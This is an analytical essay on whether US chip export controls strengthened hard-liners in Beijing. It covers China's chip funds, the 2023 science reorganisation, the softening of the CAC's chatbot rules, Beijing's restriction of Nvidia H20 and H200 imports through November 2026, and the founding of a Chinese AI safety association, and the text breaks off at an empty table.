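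The government renewed the national chip fund in 2019 with another $35 billion, and local governments set up 15 funds worth a further $25 billion. A State Council document of July 2020 exempted most chip companies from most import duties and profit taxes. The subsidies also shifted from profitable markets to the parts of the supply chain where China depended on foreigners. By then Washington had imposed sanctions on Huawei, China's largest telecommunications company, and the Dutch government had blocked exports of the most advanced chip-making machines. An American official told CSIS that China's effort to remove American technology was "already an eleven" on a scale of one to ten before October 2022.

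This history counts against the claim if the test begins in October 2022, because the policy was already in place by then, though earlier US pressure had helped bring it about. The ZTE ban looks like a fairly clear case of US hostility strengthening advocates of self-reliance. They had been asking for domestic substitutes for years, and the 2018 ban gave them an example that every official could understand. Trump's reprieve saved the company but did not undo this effect, which fits the expectation that funding and offices created under pressure tend to outlast it.

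### The science reorganisation of March 2023

Five months after the controls, China's legislature approved a government reorganisation that included science policy. The main change was the creation of a Party body, the Central Science and Technology Commission. According to the *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* (2023), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the commission decides on major research projects, directs the placement of national laboratories and coordinates civilian research with military research. It replaced four temporary "leading groups". Three had belonged to the State Council, China's cabinet, so authority over science strategy moved from the government to the Party.

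State Councillor Xiao Jie gave legislators the official explanation for the restructuring. He said China needed better leadership of science in the face of international competition and "external containment and suppression", according to Xinhua's *China to restructure ministry in sci-tech self-reliance drive* (2023), but he did not mention the chip controls.

*Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System* (Naughton, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of the reform. It reports that Chinese observers saw the commission as the body directing the country's response to American sanctions. It also notes that China had created similar high-level bodies in 1962, after its split with the Soviet Union; in 1989, when Western governments cut off military technology after the Tiananmen Square crackdown; and in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy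 in Belgrade.

The precedents suggest that China's leaders respond to foreign threats by centralising science, though the pattern would be more convincing if the list also included foreign shocks after which they did not. Different people were in charge each time, so a foreign threat does not determine which officials will benefit from the response. Premier Zhou Enlai ran the 1962 body, which oversaw the nuclear weapons programme. Premier Li Peng headed the 1989 body, which kept strategic projects under civilian control. The 1999 body belonged to the military leadership.

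Naughton and colleagues also report that a formal redesign of the science system had been under way since 2018. The October controls may have raised the rank of the new commission or sped up its creation, but they came too late to have started the process.

### What the science ministry lost

The science ministry moved closer to power by becoming the new commission's office, but in exchange it gave up much of its daily work. Caixin's *Why China Is Restructuring Its Science and Tech Ministry* (2023) lists the ministries for agriculture, the environment and industry, the health commission and the NDRC among the bodies that took over this work. The biggest loss was the supervision of 169 high-technology zones, which went to the industry ministry. According to the science ministry's figures, these zones produced 13.3% of China's GDP in 2020, and their firms accounted for 49% of all research spending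 by companies.

The ministry also lost four agencies that managed research grants, whose science budgets totaled about 24 billion yuan ($3.3 billion) in 2022. The two largest agencies went to the National Natural Science Foundation, which supports basic research.

Although the ministry's losses in 2023 came after the chip controls, most of them had little to do with the United States. They settled a domestic dispute almost twenty years old. In 2004 the biologist Rao Yi and two co-authors argued in *Nature* that the ministry's administrators controlled too much money and understood too little science. A 2018 reform was meant to take project management away from the administrators, but it largely failed. The 2023 plan was a second attempt, and Rao publicly claimed vindication.

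None of the ministry's duties went to a security agency, although the reform's language repeatedly invoked security. One Chinese scholar quoted by Naughton and colleagues wrote that the new research system treated national security as its highest objective. Security here mostly meant a supply of technology that foreigners could not interrupt, and planners and industrial ministries were best placed to provide it.

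### The "whole-nation" approach and the third chip fund

The restructured ministry's main task is to promote what officials call the new-style whole-nation system. The old version, from the 1960s, concentrated the country's best scientists and almost unlimited resources on a few weapons. In the new version, the government names a target, often a product China has to import, and makes a lead organisation responsible for it. That organisation assembles a consortium of laboratories, universities and companies, which may compete for parts of the work. In one project, for a type of chip used in radio equipment, an institute of a state-owned electronics group led 21 partners. Eleven were companies, and only two of those were private.

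Officials had applied the term "new whole-of-nation system" to the 2006 megaprojects since the early 2010s. The Party made the system an official objective in October 2019, and Xi presided over a resolution to improve it in September 2022, the month before the controls. Some experts wanted to limit its reach. Yang Hongshan of Renmin University argued that companies were already doing well in AI applications and that the state should protect their drive. The system therefore did more to promote self-reliance in chips than to promote state direction of AI as a whole.

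The third national chip fund followed on 24 May 2024. Zhang's *China Sets Up Largest of Three Chip-Focused Big Funds With USD47.5 Billion* (2024) reported that it was the largest of the three and had 19 investors, including the finance ministry. Its registered capital was 344 billion yuan. Six state-owned banks pledged 114 billion yuan of this, about a third, according to MNI's *China Establishes National Fund For Integrated Circuit* (2024). Caixin's *China Piles $47.5 Billion Into ‘Big Fund III’ to Boost Chip Development* (2024) linked the fund to an escalating technology race with the United States.

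The third fund's size is less striking when compared with the first two. China launched the funds five years apart, in 2014, 2019 and 2024. In dollars, the second was about 67% larger than the first, and the third about 36% larger than the second. If the 2022 controls had greatly strengthened the case for subsidies, the third fund might have come early or brought a larger percentage increase than the second. It did neither, so it is better evidence that China was continuing an existing policy than that power shifted after October 2022. The figures are also for registered capital, which is money committed, not money spent.

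### What the controls added

By the summer of 2022, China's chip programme was in trouble. Several leaders of the national fund had been arrested on corruption charges, and 3,470 Chinese chip companies closed in the first eight months of the year, compared with 1,397 in all of 2020. Finance officials might have used this record to argue for cuts, but that would have been very hard after the US imposed its controls in October. This is conjecture, since no record of the internal debate is public, but shielding the programme from cuts may be the most important thing the controls did for self-reliance advocates.

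Soon after the 2022 controls, reports appeared of a proposed subsidy package of more than 1 trillion yuan ($143 billion), but by January 2023 Bloomberg's sources said it was on hold. If advocates of self-reliance did ask for that sum, even a move as hostile as the chip controls did not get it for them quickly. China's government spending on science had grown by less than 2% a year from 2019 to 2022, after years of rapid growth, so the new priority of self-reliance had to compete for money in a tight budget.

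The controls affected companies more, because they worked like a tariff on the best foreign goods. Chinese AI companies had preferred Nvidia partly because most programmers already used its software, and chip factories had preferred American machines. Both now had to consider Chinese suppliers. One popular chip-industry account on WeChat told factories that supporting domestic equipment and materials should now be their top goal, and warned them not to return to "the old ways".

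Huawei gained most visibly. In 2023 it released a smartphone with a 7-nanometre chip made in China, which many people had thought the controls would prevent. In an analysis of the phone, CSIS described Huawei as effectively the leader of the state-backed chip effort, with a privileged position to influence policy. Huawei had thus become an adviser on how to replace its American rivals, which it had its own reasons to keep out of China. But Washington had been restricting Huawei since 2019, so the 2022 controls only partly explain its gains.

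The October 2022 controls therefore probably sped up China's push for self-reliance and widened support for it, but had less effect on its direction. Later changes to the limits on Nvidia's sales are a better test because some tightened the limits and others loosened them.

### The generative AI rules

While planners were gaining influence over chip policy, the CAC was writing rules for chatbots. The draft it issued alone on 11 April 2023 continued the approach of the previous few years, when China had imposed strict rules on online platforms. The requirement that training data and output be true and accurate attracted the most attention, but other clauses were also severe compared with the final text of July 2023.

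| Subject | CAC draft, April 2023 | Final rules, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developers must guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Developers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Developers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Research and internal use | No exemption | Exempt if the service is not offered to the public in China |
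| Unlawful output | Developers must prevent its recurrence within three months, for example by retraining the model | Developers must remove it promptly, correct the model and report it; no fixed deadline for retraining |
| Penalties | Fines of up to 100,000 yuan where no other law applies | No fines of its own |
| Chips | Not mentioned | Encourages independent Chinese innovation in chips |

The changes to the data and output clauses mattered most. Under the draft, a single false sentence from a chatbot would have put its developer in breach. The final rules instead required developers to make an effort, which they could document. The research exemption let laboratories train and test models without first meeting rules designed for public services.

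The final rules also kept many controls. Chatbots still had to uphold "core socialist values", and any that could influence public opinion had to pass a security assessment and register with the CAC. A standards committee linked to the CAC then wrote detailed tests for them. Companies filed 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment, so the CAC's workload grew even as its rules became easier to satisfy.

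### Who argued for softer rules

Scholars and technology companies opposed the draft, though their interests differed. The scholars held roundtables and published proposed changes to particular clauses, while the companies lobbied more quietly. Baidu, which runs China's main search engine, had released its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users a month before the draft appeared, and strict rules could have prevented a wider release. Many of the scholars' suggestions appeared in the final text, but this does not prove that their arguments caused the changes, because officials who already wanted softer rules could have used the comments as support.

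The legal scholar Zhang Linghan titled an analysis "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", a phrase common in Party circles. When the CAC defends a strict rule on security grounds, opponents can reply on the same grounds that a China without capable AI of its own will be at the mercy of those who have it. By this reasoning, each obstacle to a Chinese developer also harms security, and the regulator should take that harm into account.

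US pressure strengthens this reply. A slow domestic industry would be a commercial problem if Chinese companies could rely on foreign chips and models, but it becomes a strategic one once foreigners have shown that they will cut off supplies. Officials who classify AI as a security matter will therefore not always favour the police or the censors. In 2023 that classification helped people who wanted fewer restrictions on Chinese companies.

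### The NDRC's signature

Seven agencies signed the final rules, and the NDRC, China's planning agency, was listed second, after the CAC. Carnegie's analysts see this as a sign of the NDRC's new importance and add that such rankings affect budgets and careers.

The order of the agencies may mean less than it seems to. After the CAC, they appear in the State Council's normal order for its ministries, which always puts the NDRC before the other five, so once the NDRC had signed, it would have come second anyway.

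It is more informative that the NDRC signed at all. According to Sheehan, the CAC, the industry ministry, the police and the market regulator issued the rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, and the first three issued the rules on deepfakes in November 2022. The NDRC signed neither set of rules. Within eight months of the deepfake rules, an agency responsible for growth had entered a field that the CAC had led with agencies concerned mostly with industry, policing and markets.

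The NDRC's other gains in 2023 point the same way. It gained the National Data Administration in the March reorganisation, according to NPC Observer (2023), a website on China's legislature. It also promoted "consistency evaluations", which require agencies to assess the economic effects of new regulations, including effects on business confidence. This gives planners a reason to examine other agencies' rules. The police signed all three sets of final rules, so they kept their role but did not visibly gain influence.

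### ChatGPT and the weak economy

China softened the rules nine months after the chip controls, but two other shocks came in between. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and China's economy was weak. Growth fell to 3.1% in 2022, the second-lowest rate in at least four decades, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, just before the final rules appeared. Protests against pandemic lockdowns in November and December 2022 made economic recovery even more urgent.

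The dates partly help to separate these causes. The CAC finished its deepfake rules on 25 November 2022, seven weeks after the controls and five days before ChatGPT. The rules were strict, and the NDRC had no part in them. This suggests that the controls alone did not make regulators more lenient, but the CAC had been preparing the rules since January, and they may have been too far along to change.

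When the CAC issued its April draft, it had known about the chip controls for six months and ChatGPT for more than four, yet no developer could fully obey the rules it proposed. Neither shock had changed the CAC's own preferences. The rules changed after other agencies, scholars and companies became involved, which looks more like a shift in influence than one agency learning from events. Xi or another senior leader could still have forced the CAC to accept the NDRC's involvement.

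The chip controls seem to have been at most a contributing cause of the softening in 2023. Some softening would have been likely without them, because ChatGPT would still have exposed China's lag and the economy would still have needed help. Without ChatGPT, there would hardly have been a chatbot rule to soften that year. The controls did make catching up look harder, and nobody in Beijing knew at the time that stockpiled chips and weaker Nvidia chips designed to comply with the controls would reduce their effect. The Carnegie analysts place all three shocks within a longer cycle in which Chinese policy swings between control and growth.

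The case is informative about the claim even if the controls did not cause the softening. If US pressure reliably strengthened every kind of hard-liner, the CAC's strict draft should have fared well in the months after the most severe chip controls to date. Instead, the CAC had to retreat, and officials interested in growth and domestic technology gained a say. Pressure can therefore coincide with stronger self-reliance and weaker control over AI companies, and may even contribute to both. This is only moderate evidence, because ChatGPT and the economy could have hidden any effect US pressure had in favor of stricter control.

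### Security work that the controls created

The controls also gave some Chinese security officials new work outside AI regulation. To enforce the controls, American officials and companies had to find out who was really buying chips and whether a Chinese customer was a front for the armed forces. Consulting firms in China did some of this research, and US intelligence agencies gave more help with enforcement. A consultant who traces a shell company's owners for an American client may look much like a spy to a Chinese counter-espionage officer.

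In spring 2023 Chinese authorities began a crackdown on foreign consulting firms, including those that helped clients comply with export controls. CSIS's study of China's chip strategy links the crackdown to those controls. The American measure thus plausibly, and fairly directly, strengthened the security agencies. But the controls cannot explain all of the tougher approach to espionage, because legislators were already considering a first draft of the revised Counter-Espionage Law in August 2022, before the controls were announced.

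The CAC was about to lose an argument over Chinese chatbots, but the dispute also made it useful to the leadership for acting against American companies. At the end of March 2023, less than two weeks before it published the strict chatbot draft, it opened a cybersecurity review of Micron, an American memory chip maker. CSIS counts the review as retaliation. The CAC gained no new duty, since it already had the power to conduct such reviews and had used it in 2021 against the Chinese ride-hailing company Didi.

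## Nvidia's chips since 2025

Between April 2025 and November 2026, the US government tightened, loosened and then tightened again its limits on Nvidia's sales to China. In the looser periods, Beijing began to keep the chips out itself, while Chinese AI companies tried to buy as many as they could. This suggests that US pressure was not the main source of the self-reliance advocates' influence, because they would then have lost ground when the limits loosened, or at least stopped gaining it.

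### The H20 and the CAC's summons

Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers, with performance low enough to comply with the American controls. In April 2025 the Trump administration decided that the H20 needed a licence too, which stopped sales. In July it said it would grant the licences.

About two weeks later, on 31 July, the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain security risks in the H20 and provide supporting documents, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). Citing China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, the CAC said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips contained mature technology for tracking them and shutting them down remotely (TRT World, 2025). Nvidia replied that its chips had no such "backdoors" (Fortune, 2025). In August Chinese officials advised companies to avoid the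 H20, especially for government work, but did not formally ban it.

The CAC also mentioned US lawmakers who wanted exported chips to carry tracking technology. Members of Congress were thus giving the CAC an argument for keeping the H20 out of China while the White House was letting it back in. This makes the summer of 2025 a less clean test of the effects of US easing than it seems from the dates alone.

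The CAC's summons of Nvidia is weak evidence that the agency had gained power. The summons relied on existing laws, as the CAC's review of Micron had in 2023. US pressure was rising during the Micron review and falling when the CAC summoned Nvidia, so the agency was probably responding to something else, such as the state of the trade dispute or its own distrust of American hardware.

### The H200 at the Chinese border

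The H200 is a much more powerful chip, which companies use to train and run AI models. In December 2025, after a summit with Xi, Trump said that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers. On 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review.

The rule capped shipments of a chip to China at half the number shipped to customers in the United States, and exporters had to certify that Chinese orders would not delay American ones. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment before it left the country. Applicants also had to list any users in China who would use the chips remotely. A Chinese official who already worried about backdoors had reason to dislike the testing and the user lists, since Americans would handle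 the chips before delivery and learn who would use them remotely.

A week before Washington's rule appeared, officials in Beijing had asked some companies to halt their H200 orders, and a requirement to buy Chinese chips seemed to be on the way, according to *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* (Nusca, 2026). In the week of the rule, customs authorities told customs agents that the chips could not enter China. Officials also called technology companies to meetings and told them not to buy the H200 unless necessary. One person briefed on the matter called this "basically a ban for now", according to a Reuters story in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Suppliers of H200 parts, who had been working around the clock for deliveries as early as March, paused production, according to a report on LexisNexis.

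The ban was never total, and by late January Beijing had apparently approved a first batch of buyers. But in July Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, told Congress that only a very small quantity of the chips had reached the mainland or Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

That month China's position softened. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that the government planned to let selected companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up DeepSeek, buy limited numbers of H200s if they could explain why Chinese chips would not meet their needs. Officials wanted the companies to use the H200 for training and to prefer Chinese chips for inference (running a finished model). In August ByteDance and Tencent each received a shipment, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). But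 most of the chips Washington had licensed for each company had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By November a large stock of Nvidia chips was waiting in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

| Stage | Number of H200 chips | Source |
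|---|---|---|
| Orders from Chinese companies by December 2025 | More than 2 million | LexisNexis |
| US licences | Up to 100,000 per company, for 10 companies | James; AsiaOne |
| Possible total of Chinese approvals, July 2026 | Fewer than 200,000 | AsiaOne |
| Received by November 2026 | About 10,000 each for several companies | AsiaOne |
| Waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 | AsiaOne |

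If every licensed company had the full allowance, Washington was willing to let about a million H200s into mainland China, and Beijing fewer than a fifth of that. So for most of 2026, the Chinese government restricted the chips more tightly than the American government did.

The Hong Kong figure needs some caution because it comes from two unnamed people and fits badly with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). An H200 server with eight chips cost about 2 million yuan on China's unofficial market in late 2025. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy roughly 70,000 chips. Either Nvidia recorded most of the sales in some other way or the stockpile is much smaller than reported.

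### What the companies wanted, and who decided

Prices reflect the conflict between the state and the companies. By the end of October 2026 the same eight-chip server cost more than 6 million yuan, about three times as much as a year earlier. Buyers turned to intermediaries and indirect routes. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that complies with US rules. Some of these orders may be hoarding by companies that expect to lose access, but buyers would not pay three times as much for chips that domestic products could replace.

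It is much harder to tell who in Beijing made the decisions. The January reports name only customs, which enforces import policy more than it makes it. Reuters asked the NDRC and the industry ministry about the chips in Hong Kong, which suggests its reporters thought those two were responsible, but neither replied. Both are economic agencies with their own interests in a strong domestic chip industry. Nothing in these events required the MSS or the police to take charge.

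When the United States relaxed its ban on the H200, Chinese officials gained more discretion over AI companies, whichever officials decide on purchases. Under the ban, American officials determined whether a Chinese company could get the chip. Afterward, a Chinese company had to justify its purchase to its own government, where an official could approve ByteDance's request and refuse a rival's. This suggests that relief from US pressure can also empower officials in Beijing, which the claim that pressure empowers them doesn't predict.

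### New curbs before the Shenzhen summit

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Washington tightened its AI chip rules again. Chinese companies had been training models on advanced chips in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. The new rule requires overseas data centres to get American approval to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power. Companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need licences to receive advanced chips. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the rule exempts systems that online retailers and social media companies use, and that Chinese companies can still rent computing power inside the United States.

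American politics seems to have strongly influenced the timing. Critics were attacking the Commerce Department for failing to stop chip smuggling and access through foreign data centres. The department said in a statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026). The day after the rule came out, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping its licensed H200-generation chips to China, but she did not say why.

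Chinese AI companies were now short of options both at home and abroad. Beijing's import limits had given them a reason to use chips in other countries, and Washington had restricted the places where they did so.

The official Chinese response came from diplomats and trade officials. The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and promised "necessary steps", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, but also hoped to return to consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Both ministries said the rule went against what the two leaders had agreed.

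China could retaliate simply by letting its suspension of a ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States expire on 27 November. Yet the summit went ahead warmly, as Ng (2026) described in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and the new curbs did not immediately sideline the officials who manage relations with Washington. A few days is too short to show much more than that.

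### The ratchet

According to the ratchet argument, US pressure creates agencies, funds and companies in China that keep their influence when the pressure eases. The national chip fund still has money to invest, and Huawei still wants customers. If China went back to Nvidia, domestic chipmakers would lose sales, and officials who have spent years promoting Chinese chips would look foolish. All of these groups can keep arguing for protection without a new American threat.

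The second half of the argument is that Chinese planners learned that American permission could disappear within months, even if each concession was welcome. Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, released it in July, opened sales of the H200 that winter, and restricted overseas computing the following November. Suppose a planner puts the chance of a cut-off at 30% a year, a number invented for illustration. The chance of three uninterrupted years is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so a Chinese chip that is clearly worse could still be the better basis for a three-year project. On this view, an easing of controls that might not last does little for the people in Beijing who favour trade, and can embarrass them later.

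In January 2026, Washington offered a much better chip than the H20 and Chinese officials turned it away, which fits the ratchet argument well. But the argument does not easily explain the chips in Hong Kong. Nvidia has already shipped these, so a later change in American licensing cannot stop their delivery. Fear of an unreliable supplier is a good reason not to build a data centre around future shipments, but a much weaker reason to leave finished chips in a warehouse. A wish to protect Chinese chipmakers' sales explains that better. If a ratchet is at work here, it probably comes more from the interests that US pressure created than from fear of relying on American suppliers.

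July's partial opening also suggests that those interests have limited power. If Huawei and its allies could veto imports, they probably would not have let their largest potential customers buy H200s for training. They seem to have kept preferential treatment for inference but lost some of the training market, at least for now.

### Was refusal always the plan?

A simpler account is that Beijing always meant to replace foreign chips and never cared much about what Washington permitted. China's chip fund and import substitution targets predate all of these controls. Analysts Feng interviewed described the July opening in this way, as a compromise that would relieve a training bottleneck while Chinese manufacturers caught up. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai export-control lawyer, said that domestic chips were unlikely to close the gap soon. If this account is right, imports should fall as Chinese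 chips become better and more plentiful.

Beijing was strictest where Chinese chips could do the job and most flexible where they could not, which supports this account. That flexibility also casts doubt on the CAC's stated reason for acting against the H20. If officials had seriously believed that Nvidia could switch off its chips from abroad, they would have been reckless to put tens of thousands of a stronger Nvidia chip into the country's leading AI companies. The CAC may have had real concerns, but those concerns did not decide the policy.

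This account explains less well why Beijing went from subsidising Chinese chips to blocking American ones. Before 2022 Beijing had funded a domestic industry for years and still let Nvidia dominate the market. Defenders of the set-course view can answer that China had no replacement for Nvidia's chips then, and that Beijing would have closed the market once Huawei's chips were good enough, whatever the United States did. The dispute therefore depends on whether China would have rejected the H200 in 2026 if it had never faced US controls.

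### Was refusal a bargaining move?

Beijing may also have rejected the chips to get something better. Stan describes the trade truce as resting on an unwritten exchange in which Washington holds off on new technology curbs and China keeps critical minerals flowing. Beijing may not want to appear grateful for a second-best chip, particularly one on which the United States collects a 25% tariff. Rejecting the H200 could show that China will not trade minerals for it and wants a more advanced chip or a lasting end to the controls instead.

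The timing gives this reading modest support at best. China's limited opening came two months after Trump visited Beijing in May, but chips remained in the Hong Kong warehouses after another summit in September. A larger problem is that pressure works better when the other side knows what is being demanded, and The Standard's report described Beijing's motives as unclear. Oral orders to customs agents would also be an odd way to send a message to the White House, though Beijing may have stated its terms in private. The refusal could also have begun as industrial policy and later become useful in negotiations, in which case this account and the previous one are both partly right.

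### Do controls make companies depend on the state?

A different argument starts with the companies. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that American controls strengthen the Chinese state's hold over AI companies. The argument has four steps:

1. Controls reduce the supply of foreign chips.
2. Companies come to rely more on Chinese computing power, which the state subsidises and helps to allocate.
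3. That reliance makes it profitable to anticipate what the government wants.
4. To meet the government's performance targets, companies take capabilities wherever they can find them, including through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

Distillation of American models then leads Washington to tighten the controls, and the process starts again.

Local subsidies are Sun's main evidence for the second step. Yizhuang, a development zone in Beijing, repays 40% of computing costs for companies that use Chinese chips and 30% for those that don't. Hangzhou offers 30% and 20%. Once a company has adapted its software to a Chinese chip, switching back is expensive. Sun adds that companies offering AI to the public have already accepted the state's rules on content by registering with the CAC.

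The mechanism is plausible for small companies, but the amounts are too small to explain the behaviour of the largest ones. Yizhuang's programme distributes 100 million yuan a year, enough to buy about 16 H200 servers at October 2026 prices. In its first round, Shenzhen gave about 40 companies an average of 5 million yuan each, less than the price of one server. ByteDance does not need to please a city government for sums this small. If it depends on the state, this is mainly because officials decide which chips it may import.

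Sun also discusses Manus, a Chinese-founded AI company that moved to Singapore, used American models and agreed to be bought by Meta for $2 billion. In April 2026 a review body led by the NDRC and the commerce ministry ordered the parties to withdraw the deal. Sun presents this as the threat behind the subsidies. But Beijing stopped the sale even though Manus had avoided nearly all the forms of dependence that Sun describes. This suggests that the Chinese government can control AI companies without relying on American chip controls.

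The process Sun describes begins with Washington cutting the supply of chips, but in the H200 episode in 2026, Beijing did much of the cutting. Sun acknowledges that looser controls would leave the subsidies in place. But if companies became more dependent on the state while Washington was easing its controls, US pressure is only one source of that dependence, and perhaps not the main one.

The controls may still be working as intended. Sun accepts that they have raised Chinese costs, slowed some transfers of capability and preserved part of the American lead. He cites the researcher Lennart Heim's estimate that the United States has ten times China's computing capacity. Heim also thinks China can still train competitive individual models, because training a leading model takes only a fraction of a country's total computing power. The shortage would then limit how many people and businesses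 can use AI more than it limits training, and the tripling of server prices is good evidence that the shortage is real. By Sun's reasoning, the process would break down if Chinese chips became too poor to produce competitive models, because companies that depended on the state would then fail instead of being rewarded.

A real chip shortage also gives China's richest technology companies a strong reason to lobby against the self-reliance advocates, an effect the ratchet argument leaves out. In July 2026 these companies got part of what they wanted. American controls can thus strengthen Chinese chipmakers and create opposition to them among the companies that use chips.

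### Evidence that would separate the readings

The best test would be for Washington to keep chip sales open under unchanged rules for several years. If Beijing loosened its limits as its officials came to trust the supply, that would support the part of the ratchet argument that says US controls taught Beijing to distrust it. If the limits stayed tight, domestic interests or a long-standing plan would explain them better. Such a period looks unlikely, since the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

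Other evidence could come sooner. If Beijing is following a replacement plan, it will close each part of the market when Chinese chips become adequate for it, starting with inference, regardless of relations with Washington. If Beijing is bargaining, it will suddenly approve chips after particular American concessions, including chips that compete directly with Huawei's. To support the ratchet over the replacement plan, researchers would need evidence that bodies owing their authority to US pressure, such as the offices that manage the response to sanctions, opposed imports that older economic agencies were ready to allow. Internal documents or interviews with well-placed sources might provide this evidence, but import statistics could not.

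The stock of chips in Hong Kong is the most immediate test, if it is anywhere near as large as reported. The November curbs worsened Chinese companies' shortage, which strengthens their case for releasing the chips, but also gave self-reliance advocates a new example of American hostility. If Beijing releases the chips in bulk without any American concession, it will have put the companies' need for computing power ahead of both avoiding dependence and protecting domestic chipmakers.

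## Scientists who want cooperation on AI risk

The disputes over chips mostly involved planners, regulators and companies. A much smaller group of scientists and scholars wants to work with foreigners on severe AI risks. Between 2023 and 2026 this group gained a national organisation, and language close to theirs appeared in some of the Party's main policy documents. The claim about Beijing implies that they should have lost influence as US pressure grew. Over the same years, Washington and Beijing both made it harder for Chinese AI researchers to meet foreigners.

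### Four advocates and their access to leaders

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) profiles four people who helped build the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA).

Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. He leads the College of AI at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and graduates of his undergraduate programme work at many of China's leading AI start-ups. In 2024 Xi praised his scientific work in a public letter. That July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yao warned that people had found a way to create a species far more powerful than themselves and would be "eliminated" if they did nothing. He helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, in which Chinese and Western scientists issue joint warnings.

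Xue Lan, the Tsinghua policy scholar who has chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance, also advises the State Council, China's cabinet. In 2024 he and Yao joined other researchers in warning in *Science* of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sits on the same ministry committee and has told the UN Security Council that advanced AI might cause human extinction. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, made her reputation in diplomacy rather than science. Her centre at Tsinghua has held discussions on AI and security with American think tanks since 2019.

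All four can reach officials, but it is hard to say how often they reach the top leaders. Xi's letter to Yao honoured a famous scientist and does not show that Xi has asked for his advice on AI risk. None of the four was the speaker at the Politburo's study session on AI in April 2025. Xue reaches officials through government committees, so his access is more regular but also depends more on which ministry is in favour.

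### From Bletchley to Paris

In November 2023 Britain held an international summit at Bletchley Park on the most advanced AI systems, and invited China despite considerable criticism. China, the United States and others signed a declaration that such systems could cause catastrophic harm. At the summit, Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government body that studies and tests AI models for dangers. Some of China's leading AI thinkers then wanted China to have one too.

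The idea surfaced publicly in June 2024 at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research centre. Several Chinese panellists spoke warmly of a possible institute after Max Tegmark, a US-based researcher, raised the subject. Over the next few months the national government made no announcement, but groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up institutions that might become the national institute, and websites appeared that already claimed to represent it. Zeng was especially active. He announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" that June, presented a similar network at the United Nations in September, and later headed a safety institute for the city of Beijing.

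Canada, France and India provided another model for an institute by sharing the work among existing organisations instead of building a new agency. CnAISDA took the same form when it launched in February 2025 at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris. Its members include Tsinghua, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Institute of Automation, where Zeng works. Because CnAISDA was a network, the government did not have to choose among the rival bids, although Tsinghua supplied the address and telephone number.

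The China Center for Information Industry Development is a surprising member because it has little connection with AI. It belongs to the industry ministry and coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the national chip industry association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to represent development as a balance to safety. The AI association's name reflects a similar compromise, with "safety" first in English and "development" first in Chinese.

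Singer and colleagues base this history on dozens of interviews and a survey of hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Party documents. People who helped found an institution have some reason to describe it as their own achievement, and the authors do not simply accept their account. They think the government probably gave its support mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions of AI, and less out of fear of catastrophe.

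China may have wanted to join international work on AI safety partly because it had been excluded. When governments formed an international network of safety institutes under American leadership, they left China out. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) interprets CnAISDA as a bid to be included. Even Chinese officials who did not care about extinction could have resented being left out. If so, the American-led exclusion gave advocates of cooperation on AI risk something to offer their government.

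If officials valued these experts mainly as representatives abroad, the experts' standing depended partly on foreigners being willing and able to meet them. American limits on contact could then weaken the experts in Beijing even if no Chinese security official acted against them. This claim is more specific than the general idea that hostility favours hard-liners, and the record of meetings after February 2025 is important for testing it.

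### The leadership's words on AI safety

Three texts are the best evidence that the advocates' concerns reached the leadership. The first came from the Third Plenum of July 2024, where the Party's Central Committee set economic and social policy for the next five years. For the plenum, the table draws on Singer and colleagues. For the Politburo session, it draws on *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter by the consultancy Concordia AI. The newsletter's special issue *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) covers the plan for 2026 to 2030.

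| Text | What it promises on AI safety | Risks it specifies |
|---|---|---|
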